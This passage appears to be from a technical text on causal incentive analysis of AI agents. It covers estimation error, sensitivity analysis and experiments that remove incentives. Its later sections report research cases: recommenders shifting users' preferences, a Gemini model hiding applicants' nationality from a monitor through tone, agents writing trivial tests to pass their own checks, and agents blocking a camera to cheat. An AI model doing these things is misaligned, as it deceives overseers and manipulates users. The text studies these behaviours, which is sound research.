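An estimate of a causal effect combines a formula, which comes from the diagram, with frequencies, which come from data. Bellot (2026), in *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation*, studies how errors in the frequencies grow. Let $X$ be an action, $Y$ an outcome of size at most $K$, and $Z$ an observed variable that affects both. The average outcome if everyone received action $x$ is

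$$\mathbb{E}[Y_x] = \sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z].$$

If a share $\delta$ of the probability in the data is in the wrong place, the worst-case error in this average is at least of the order of

$$K \cdot \delta \cdot \max_z \frac{1}{P(x \mid z)}.$$

For example, suppose half the users in a recommender's logs are placid, and only 1% of them saw political posts, so these sessions make up 0.5% of the logs. A fault then records false clicks in 0.1% of all sessions, all of them within that 0.5%. This raises the click rate in those sessions by 20 percentage points, and the estimated click rate from showing everyone political posts by 10. The error in the estimate is a hundred times the share of sessions with false clicks, because $1/P(x \mid z)$ is 100. If the recommender had chosen posts by tossing a coin, the same fault could have moved the estimate by at most 0.2 points.

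Hidden common causes can make this much worse. *Stability of Causal Inference* (Schulman and Srivastava, 2016) measures the effect by a condition number, the factor by which a small relative error in the data can grow in the answer. It constructs diagrams with $n$ observed variables where this factor is of the order of $\exp(n^{0.49})$ or more, which is about 14,000 for 100 variables, ignoring constants. Small linear models can be unstable too. *Stability of Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference* (Sankararaman, Louis and Goyal, 2019) proves that one class of linear models is stable under a condition that random weights often meet, but it also constructs a four-variable model whose condition number has no upper limit.

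Errors in the arrows are closer to our problem. In the supplement to their paper, Schulman and Srivastava consider deleting weak arrows whose strengths add up to $\varepsilon$. Some distribution that fits the smaller graph then gives every outcome at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its true probability. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is just under 1% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Whether 1% is harmless depends on how much the rest of the calculation magnifies it.

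A verdict of "no incentive" depends only on the arrows, so a calculation has no errors in frequencies to magnify. The bounds matter when an analyst measures an incentive or learns the diagram from data. For the second case, Bellot also shows that an estimate from the single best-fitting model can jump when the data change slightly, because a different model becomes the best fit, whereas an average over all the plausible models changes smoothly. If a diagram without a path to the reward has 51% of the weight and a diagram with one has 49%, an analyst should report both figures rather than only the first diagram's verdict.

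### How strong an omitted influence must be

Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn a conclusion. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

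Suppose the recommender's engineers want to leave out the arrow from agitation to clicks because they find no correlation between the two among users who saw the same post. A hidden variable, such as how busy a user is, might mask a real effect. If the relationships are linear and all three variables are scaled to have variance 1, a hidden variable that changes agitation by $a$ and clicks by $c$ can mask an effect of $-ac$. Busyness could therefore hide an effect of 0.1 if it raised agitation by 0.4 and lowered clicks by 0.25.

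The engineers don't know $a$ or $c$, but they may be able to bound them. Suppose a hidden variable could explain at most a share $r$ of the variance in agitation, and at most the same share of the variance in clicks that remains once we know agitation. The largest effect it could hide is then $r/\sqrt{1-r}$.

| Largest share of variance explained | Largest hidden effect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
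| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.22 |

So an engineer who would worry about an effect of 0.1 has to argue that no hidden variable explains more than about 9.5% of each. One way to judge this is to check how much the measured variables explain.

In 2019, Carlos Cinelli and colleagues gave a general procedure for varying the strength of a doubtful arrow or hidden common cause in a linear model with any graph and plotting how the conclusion changes. The procedure suits an instrumental control incentive if the system is roughly linear, because the incentive is then a product of effects along a path. If posts change agitation by 0.31 and the hidden effect of agitation on clicks is at most 0.05, the effect of posts on clicks through agitation is at most about 0.016.

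### Sensitivity graphs

Few systems are linear, and it is hard to say how much variance an unknown variable might explain. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, instead sets a limit on the share of cases in which an assumption fails. Both this method and the incentive definitions are for variables with finitely many values.

To relax the assumption that an arrow is missing, the analyst adds the arrow and a yes-or-no node that marks the cases where the arrow may have an effect. Duarte calls the result a sensitivity graph. The analyst then caps the share of "yes" cases at $\theta$. A cap of 0 gives the original graph, and a cap of 1 removes the restriction. For each cap, an optimisation program finds the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data. Similar nodes can represent hidden common causes, or people who respond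 in a way the original model rules out.

Duarte summarises the result with a robustness value, the smallest $\theta$ at which the data no longer determine whether the effect is positive or negative. In one example, an experiment sent voters messages pressuring them to vote. The original analysis found that voting in one election made people 12.4 percentage points more likely to vote in a later one, assuming that the messages affected later voting only by getting people to vote the first time. If the messages directly affected later voting for 1.01% of people, the true effect could be zero. The estimate is fragile despite more than 229,000 observations because the messages raised later turnout by only about one percentage point overall. A second example, on whether a university degree made people less likely to vote for Brexit, has a robustness value of 6.52% for hidden common causes.

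A robustness value is no use for a verdict of "no incentive". The verdict says that an effect is exactly zero, so the slightest violation could make it positive or negative. But the share $\theta$ itself fits the definition of an instrumental control incentive very well. Suppose a diagram omits an arrow that would complete a path from the decision through $X$ to utility, and that this arrow has an effect in a share $\theta$ of cases. In all the other cases the system behaves as if the arrow were absent. The soundness proof works one noise setting at a time, so it still gives $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ there. Utility can differ only in the exceptional cases, and by no more than the gap $R$ between its highest and lowest possible values. Therefore

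$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d}]\,\big| \le \theta R.$$

This is an average over everything the agent might observe. If all the exceptional cases occur with the same observation $o$, the incentive given $o$ can be as large as $\theta R / P(o)$, up to $R$.

Value of information has a similar limit of $2\theta R$, as long as the missing arrow does not point into the decision. Making the arrow inert changes any policy's expected utility by at most $\theta R$, so it changes the gap between the best policy with the observation and the best policy without it by at most $2\theta R$.

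Response incentives have no such protection. Suppose the agent that guesses a coin toss can see the gender of the person tossing, and half the people are women. The coin is fair in 99% of tosses, but in the other 1% it lands heads for women and tails for men. Guessing heads for women and tails for men now earns 0.505 points on average instead of 0.5. This small gain makes it the only optimal policy, so gender has a response incentive. However small $\theta$ is, a missing arrow can mean that every optimal policy responds when the diagram implies that none needs to.

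### Experiments with deliberately wrong graphs

In 2026, three groups of researchers gave their methods incorrect graphs and measured how much worse the results became. None measured the effect on incentives, so their numbers don't apply here, although some of the reasons for them do.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, calculate the range of effects that a graph and a finite dataset allow, and which part of that range would probably remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. In their true graph, a hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome, and two further variables affect the outcome only through the treatment. The wrong graphs add a direct arrow from one or both of these two variables to the outcome.

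| Graph | Range of possible effects | Part that more data would probably not remove |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| One false arrow | −0.23 to 0.59 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| Two false arrows | −0.35 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.64 |

With the true graph, the analyst can conclude that the treatment helps. With either wrong graph, the analyst can't determine the sign of the effect, but the range still includes the correct one. Extra arrows that do not point into a decision have the same effect on incentive verdicts. As the last column shows, an analyst with a wrong graph would also conclude that more data could not settle the question and would look for new variables to measure, even though the fault was in the graph.

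In *Iterative Identification Closure*, Ding and Zhang (2026) present a method that determines which effects in a linear model are identifiable, meaning they can in principle be worked out from the data. They tested it with four kinds of error: missing arrows, extra arrows, missing hidden common causes and extra hidden common causes. They ran it on 500 random six-variable graphs after changing 10%, 20% or 30% of each graph, and compared the results with those from the correct graphs. Precision is the share of effects classified as identifiable that are identifiable in the correct graph.

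| Error, at a rate of 30% | Precision | Share of identifiable effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrows | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Extra arrows | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Missing hidden common causes | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| Extra hidden common causes | 98.3% | 96.5% |

The test was easy, which weakens Ding and Zhang's claim that the method is remarkably robust. With the correct graph, 92.5% of effects were identifiable, so a method that labeled every effect identifiable would have had about 92.5% precision. The graphs were also so small that error rates of 10% and 20% probably changed the same number of arrows in most of them, which would explain why the results at those rates are nearly identical. The ranking of errors by harm is still informative. Overlooking hidden common causes reduced precision the most because it led the method to label effects identifiable when they were not. This error matters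 less for conclusions about instrumental control incentives, which it can distort only indirectly.

How much a missing arrow matters depends on the question. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, simulated road scenes in which signals affect pedestrians and cars, and pedestrians affect cars. In each of ten trials, they trained neural networks on 10,000 observations of one scene, then estimated how likely a car in a different scene would be to brake if two pedestrians stepped into its path. Leaving out the arrow from signals to pedestrians made almost no difference. Leaving out the arrow from signals to cars made the estimates much worse, more so than adding arrows between unrelated objects.

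This is because the question fixes what the pedestrians do, so what usually makes them cross no longer matters. But in a model with no arrow from signals to cars, braking that the signals caused counts as an effect of the pedestrians. Whether a missing arrow affects a verdict about incentives also depends on the question. When the question is about instrumental control, a missing arrow into the user's original opinions can't affect the verdict, because no path from the decision uses that arrow, but a missing arrow from influenced opinions to the reward can overturn it.

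### Tests that can refute a diagram

A diagram implies that d-separated variables are independent, and an analyst can check this in the data. A clear dependence between such variables refutes the diagram, whether or not faithfulness holds.

For the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, the diagram implies that mood and reward are independent among users with the same stored model who saw the same post. If the designers forgot that the recommender also earns a bonus for time on the site, the engineers will find that agitated users, who stay longer, bring in more reward. They will then know that the diagram is wrong but not why, because mood might affect how long users stay, or busyness might affect both mood and time on the site.

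Passing the test is weaker evidence, because effects can cancel. Suppose agitation makes people stay two minutes longer, but agitated users tend to be busy people who would otherwise leave two minutes earlier than other users. Mood and reward are then uncorrelated, so the diagram passes even though the recommender gains two minutes from every user it agitates.

Passing the test is more useful if the engineers also calculate how large the true correlation could still be. With 10,000 sessions, an observed correlation of zero is consistent with a true correlation between about -0.02 and 0.02. They can widen this range to allow for hidden variables, using the sensitivity analysis above.

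Some diagrams are compatible with any data. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a graph with an arrow between two variables and a hidden common cause of both. Graphs with hidden variables can also imply inequalities instead of independences, which Duarte's analysis of the voting experiment partly illustrates. When Duarte drew smaller samples from the data, about 15% of them were incompatible with the model if no one could violate its assumptions, and none were if about 1% of people could. Chance variation in the smaller samples may explain this, but the result suggests that the data are close to the limit of what the original assumptions allow.

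A diagram or model that passes a test in one setting may also fail to predict what happens in another. Ejaz and Bareinboim compare two rules for when a car brakes. Under the first, it brakes if any of its pedestrian signals shows "walk". Under the second, two "walk" signals cancel out. If no car in the data has more than one signal, the rules produce identical data. At a junction where two signals show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the car brakes 80% of the time under the first rule and 20% under the second. Similarly, if engineers find in their logs that mood hardly affects the reward, they have shown this only for situations like those logged.

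### Recovering the diagram from the agent

An analyst could also try to recover a diagram from the agent's behaviour instead of drawing one and testing it. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that this is possible in principle. Their agent makes a single decision and can adapt its policy whenever someone changes its environment, for instance by fixing a variable or by choosing at random between several such changes. If the agent chooses optimally after every change, the analyst can use its policies to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. This holds for almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment and the decision does not affect any of the other variables that influence utility.

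The train example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose the train is normally on time 70% of the time, but we hold it back with probability $1 - q$ and tell the agent what $q$ is. The train is then on time with probability $0.7q$, so the agent should switch from predicting "on time" to predicting "late" when $q$ falls below $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.714$. An observer who sees only where the switch happens can reverse the calculation and recover the 70%. The observer can also test whether rain affects punctuality by repeating the experiment with and without rain and checking whether the switching point moves.

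Richens and Everitt also cover agents that are only nearly optimal. If the agent loses at most $\delta$ in expected utility after each change, we can still recover an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. In the train example, an agent that may lose up to 0.02 can switch anywhere that the two predictions are within 0.02 of each other. From a switch at 0.714, we can then infer only that the train is on time between 68.6% and 71.4% of the time. If rain lowers punctuality by just one percentage point, the switching point may not move, and the recovered diagram will then lack the arrow from rain to punctuality.

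The theorem's second condition is a more serious limitation for our purposes. An instrumental control incentive requires the decision to affect utility through another variable, and the condition excludes exactly the tasks in which the decision does this. In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a related result without this restriction, for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals over many steps in an environment they fully observe. An analyst can use such an agent's policy to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and the estimate is more accurate when the agent can achieve goals that take more steps. But these probabilities are for whole states of the environment, so the analyst still has to work out which variables within a state affect which.

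Both results also assume an agent that performs well in far more situations than most trained systems do. Carey's doubt about detecting agents by experiment applies here too, because the answer depends on which parts of the system we allow to change. If a recommender adapts to a new environment only by retraining, its policies may show what the training process can learn from data rather than what the deployed system has learned.

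An experimenter who can make all these changes could usually test the arrows directly. Studying the agent as well is useful because it acts on what it has learned, even when that is wrong. If it has wrongly learned that agitated users click more, it may agitate them even though it gains nothing by doing so, and a correct diagram of the world would not reveal this risk.

### Checking the recommender arrow by arrow

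An analyst can combine these methods by listing the missing arrows on which a verdict depends and asking how strong each could be. Take the redesigned, blind recommender again, with invented numbers. Its predictor is supposed to forecast clicks without the influence of earlier posts, and it forecasts 26 clicks per hundred users for political posts and 32 for apolitical ones. The diagram has an arrow from posts to mood, so the verdict that there is no instrumental control incentive on mood depends entirely on the absence of any route from mood to reward. There are at least four to consider:

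- mood → time on the site → bonus in the reward
- mood → clicks → stored model of the user → later predictions
- mood → logs → retrained predictor → later predictions
- mood → engagement figures → staff decisions → reward function

The engineers can check for the first route by reading the reward code. Suppose they find a bonus for time on the site, worth at most 0.05 clicks per user. The choice of post affects the mood of 40 users in a hundred, so the route is worth at most $40 \times 0.05 = 2$ clicks per hundred users. If they don't trust the figure of 40, they can assume the choice affects everyone's mood, which raises the limit to 5 clicks, or they can delete the bonus.

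For the second route, they compare each user's stored model before and after a day's browsing. If the updates could affect predictions for at most 30 of the 40 users, by at most 0.1 clicks each, this route is worth at most 3 clicks.

The third route depends on users' moods in combination, because the recommender's decision is a policy for all its users and their moods together shape the logs. Counting the users whose own mood affects their own reward would underestimate this route. The count would find almost none, since no single user's mood changes the predictor noticeably. With a predictor trained on ordinary logs, the forecast for political posts was 38 clicks instead of 26, so this route could be worth 12 clicks. The engineers can close it by training the predictor only on people whose mood earlier posts have not affected.

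They may have no way to limit the fourth route, since it depends on how colleagues react to figures that the recommender influences. In that case they should draw the arrow and accept that the diagram admits the incentive, or keep the reward function unchanged for as long as the system runs.

If they close the third and fourth routes and leave the first two open, political posts can gain at most 5 clicks per hundred users through mood. Apolitical posts lead by 6, so an optimal recommender still shows apolitical posts, even though the original verdict of "no incentive" may be false. This conclusion would no longer follow if the recommender had access to users' temperaments, because it could then show political posts to the 40 suggestible users alone. For those users, the forecasts are 8 clicks for political posts and 12 for apolitical posts, and a hidden gain of up to 5 could reverse that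 4-click lead.

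## What experiments with trained agents show

Experiments can test whether a diagram describes the training that shaped an agent, and whether removing an incentive also removes the behaviour that worried the designers. They cannot refute the soundness theorems, which have been proved.

### A recommender that ignores its effect on preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents to disregard one kind of influence. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be the delicate variables and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent then chooses the action $a$ that maximises the expected value of

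$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}},$$

the utility that $a$ would bring if the delicate variables took the values they would have had after the default. This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, now used as a training objective. With apolitical posts as the default, it would lead the blind recommender to show apolitical posts.

In the real world, posts still affect clicks through mood, but the diagram of the new objective has no such path. The agent is trying to do well on that objective, so the theorem rules out an instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables.

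In a small example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long route and earns 1. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. Although it has no incentive to move the person, it then takes advantage of the clear path and uses the short route, which raises its average score to 1.43.

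The larger experiment uses a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and each article they are shown makes them more interested in that type. A population of neural networks learns to recommend articles by gradient descent. Every ten steps, copies of the highest-scoring networks replace the lowest-scoring ones, a method called population-based training. A network can raise its score by making its users' tastes more predictable.

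Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the site as fair game. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, calculating it as if the network had not influenced preferences. They tried three estimates of what those preferences would be:

- the users' original preferences;
- the preferences that random recommendations would have produced;
- a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at each step.

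None of these estimates depends on what the network recommends, so each removes the incentive even if it is inaccurate.

Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation grow to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics repeatedly.

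The remaining drift is a side effect, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that removing the incentive is not enough when unmotivated behaviour can do harm. For example, if the articles that interest a user most also happen to radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They compare a variable that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. One example of harm can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

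### An incentive from an outer training loop

In the original 2020 study, Krueger and colleagues examine what happens when designers do not realise that the copying step supplies an incentive. They reason informally from paths of influence and do not apply the graphical theorems, but the designers' mistake is a missing path. The designers reward each network only for its current prediction, so they picture only a path from prediction to accuracy. They then add an outer loop to tune the training, without changing the reward.

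The clearest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The agent is trained to maximise only the current round's reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour. Agents almost always learned to defect without an outer loop, but with population-based training they often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

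The outer loop explains the difference. It ranks agents by their reward in the last round before copying, when a consistent cooperator earns 0 and a consistent defector earns −0.5. The complete diagram therefore has a path that the designers left out:

- move → next round's state → next round's reward → which agents get copied

A second test, in which a deliberately bad prediction made a later target easier to predict, gave the same pattern.

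In the simulated recommender, population-based training made the networks more accurate, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Since accuracy itself causes drift, Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. Population-based training still came with more drift above 60% accuracy but with less drift below it, which suggests that only fairly strong networks could exploit the incentive.

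Their proposed fix, *context swapping*, moves agents between copies of the environment so that an agent does not benefit from its own earlier actions. In the dilemma, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although agents in populations of ten with copying every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the recommender, it slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the networks more accurate.

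### Testing what a language model intends

Both of those studies used small agents built for the purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* offers a test for systems whose goals nobody wrote down. The experimenter guarantees an outcome in advance and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, bringing about that outcome was part of its reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. Their definition has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive.

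They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where a player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. An agent trained on it ran to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. Because reaching the end and getting the coin always go together in the standard levels, good performance there cannot show which one an agent is pursuing. A diagram with the coin as the route to reward would describe the game correctly but mislead readers about what the first agent was pursuing.

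Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change meant that, under the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

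In one ambiguous case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

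A sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also give the model new information, which makes the test harder to interpret. The apple conversation is a control because it changes the prompt without supplying the outcome. A similar control for the explosive would name C-4 without claiming that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name alone would explain the refusal. The paper presents individual conversations as demonstrations and does not report how often GPT-4 gave each response, so the conversations illustrate the test better than they show what GPT-4 generally intended.

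### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In 2025, *MONA* applied the approach of removing an incentive by design to language-model agents. According to its theorem, an agent trained only on the current step's reward and an overseer's approval of that step has no instrumental control incentive on anything later. The experiments compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits each step with later rewards. Both methods use the same reward signals, so any difference in results comes from how far ahead rewards are counted when training each step.

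In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then decided whether to grant the loan, seeing only the rewritten text. By design, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. An agent could therefore score much higher by conveying nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it.

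Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to use nationality and hide this from the monitor. The model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It hid the information in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but writing that an English teacher with identical finances had an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

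The researchers changed only the nationality on each application to check what caused the decisions. This is close to a direct test of whether a decision responds to a variable. The change sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but not the MONA agent's, and the results were consistent across five runs of each method.

A second task gave a similar result over ten runs of each method. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning most of its reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that did badly on better, held-out tests. MONA earned less reward in training but produced better programs. In a third task, a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The agent that optimised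 one step at a time did not block the camera, while agents that optimised over more steps did.

These results agree with the theorem but do not extend it to every kind of cheating. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets at the current step, for example by making a bad action look good. It could also take the first step of a longer scheme by accident, if that step earned a high immediate reward.

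The guarantee also depends on where the approval comes from. In one variant of the loan task, the researchers passed the model's summary to a frozen copy of a decision-maker and based approval on how well the resulting decision turned out. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. The theorem did not fail here, because the new approval signal had added a path that its diagram lacks:

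- summary → frozen model's decision → outcome → approval

*MONA* ranks six ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers predict whether an action would help them complete the task themselves. At the other extreme, they wait for the actual final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, forecast a high score and so raise the approval, although nobody has observed an outcome. A diagram of this arrangement may have no path from the later decision to the approval, yet the forecast can reward a scheme that the diagram appears to exclude, as can a click predictor trained on logs of manipulated users.

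The original gridworld experiments calculated approval using a policy that already behaved as intended. Real overseers would not have such a policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced the gridworld and tested learned approval signals. In the best calibrated run, the agent never blocked the camera to cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the original ideal approval. Heath attributes the gap to weak optimisation rather than a return of cheating. These were small pilot runs, and an agent that usually fails at a task gives little evidence about whether a more competent agent would cheat.

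### Three explanations of a mismatch

When an agent's behaviour does not match its diagram, the diagram may be wrong, the agent may not be optimal, or the incentive may be present but too weak to matter. Krueger and colleagues draw a related distinction between incentives that are present, incentives that a training method would lead an agent to act on given enough capacity and experience, and incentives that the agent does act on.

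Agents in the prisoner's dilemma showed the same unwanted cooperation for two different reasons. With population-based training, the designers' diagram was wrong because it left out the outer loop. But some Q-learning agents also cooperated without any outer loop. These agents kept an average of the reward from each move and usually chose the move with the higher average. When their starting history was chosen to favour cooperation, 10 of 30 agents cooperated most of the time. With an ordinary start, they always learned to defect.

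The Q-learners had no incentive to cooperate, since defecting earns 0.5 more whatever happened in the previous round. Their value estimates were wrong because their current and previous moves were correlated. An agent that defects after cooperating earns 0.5 once, then loses 0.5 in each round that it keeps defecting. These repeated losses lowered the average reward for defecting until the two moves had about the same estimated value.

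Context swapping stopped the cooperation in both cases, so its success does not show what caused the cooperation. A better test is to write a consistent cooperator and a consistent defector by hand, then score them by whatever the training optimises. For population-based training, that is the reward just before copying. The cooperator scores 0 and the defector −0.5, so there is a real incentive missing from the diagram. For the Q-learner, it is the immediate reward from the same starting state. The defector scores 0.5 higher, so the diagram is right and the agent has learned badly.

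Agents can also fail to act on an incentive that their diagram admits. An appendix to *MONA* describes two language-model agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, in one case by signalling a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits.

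The higher rewards make a weak incentive an unlikely explanation. The researchers blame the learning set-up, which had to update two agents over long episodes. Another possibility is that each agent could gain by outbidding its partner, which a single-agent diagram would not show. The researchers could test this by starting both agents with the cooperative strategy and then training only one. If that agent learns to outbid its partner and earns more, the diagram left out a reason not to cooperate. If it keeps cooperating, the original agents probably had trouble learning the strategy together.

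To test whether an incentive is too weak, researchers could add a small bonus for the behaviour and raise it until the agent switches. Suppose a bland post earns 0.001 more clicks per user than a provocative one, even counting the clicks the provocative post gains through its effect on users' opinions. An optimal recommender would switch to the provocative post once the bonus exceeded 0.001. If the trained recommender switches at that point too, the incentive was real but outweighed. If it takes a bonus of 0.05, the recommender is failing to detect or act on differences that would change an optimal agent's choice. Making the original effect larger is a less reliable test, because it can also make the task harder to learn. In the simulated recommender, Krueger and colleagues got consistent results only when users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

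### Why there are so few tests

Only two of these studies, *MONA* and the one on path-specific objectives, began with a diagram that ruled out an instrumental control incentive and then trained agents accordingly. Heath repeated part of the *MONA* study. Carey wrote in 2024 that only a handful of projects had used incentive concepts in practical experiments, and suggested several reasons.

To train a recommender with a path-specific objective, designers have to know either how the agent models its influence on users or how users' preferences would change without that influence. Most leading AI systems do not contain an explicit causal model. Any causal facts they have learned may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or change them. Data on how people's preferences change can also be expensive to collect.

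The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original. *MONA* advised against training the systems of early 2025 with its own method because of this risk and because developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring. The criteria also do not measure how strong an incentive is, so Carey recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than looking for applications of the concepts.

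The tests with language models are also narrow. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced. *MONA*'s two main language-model tasks had only two steps each, and its evidence about longer plans comes from the gridworld.
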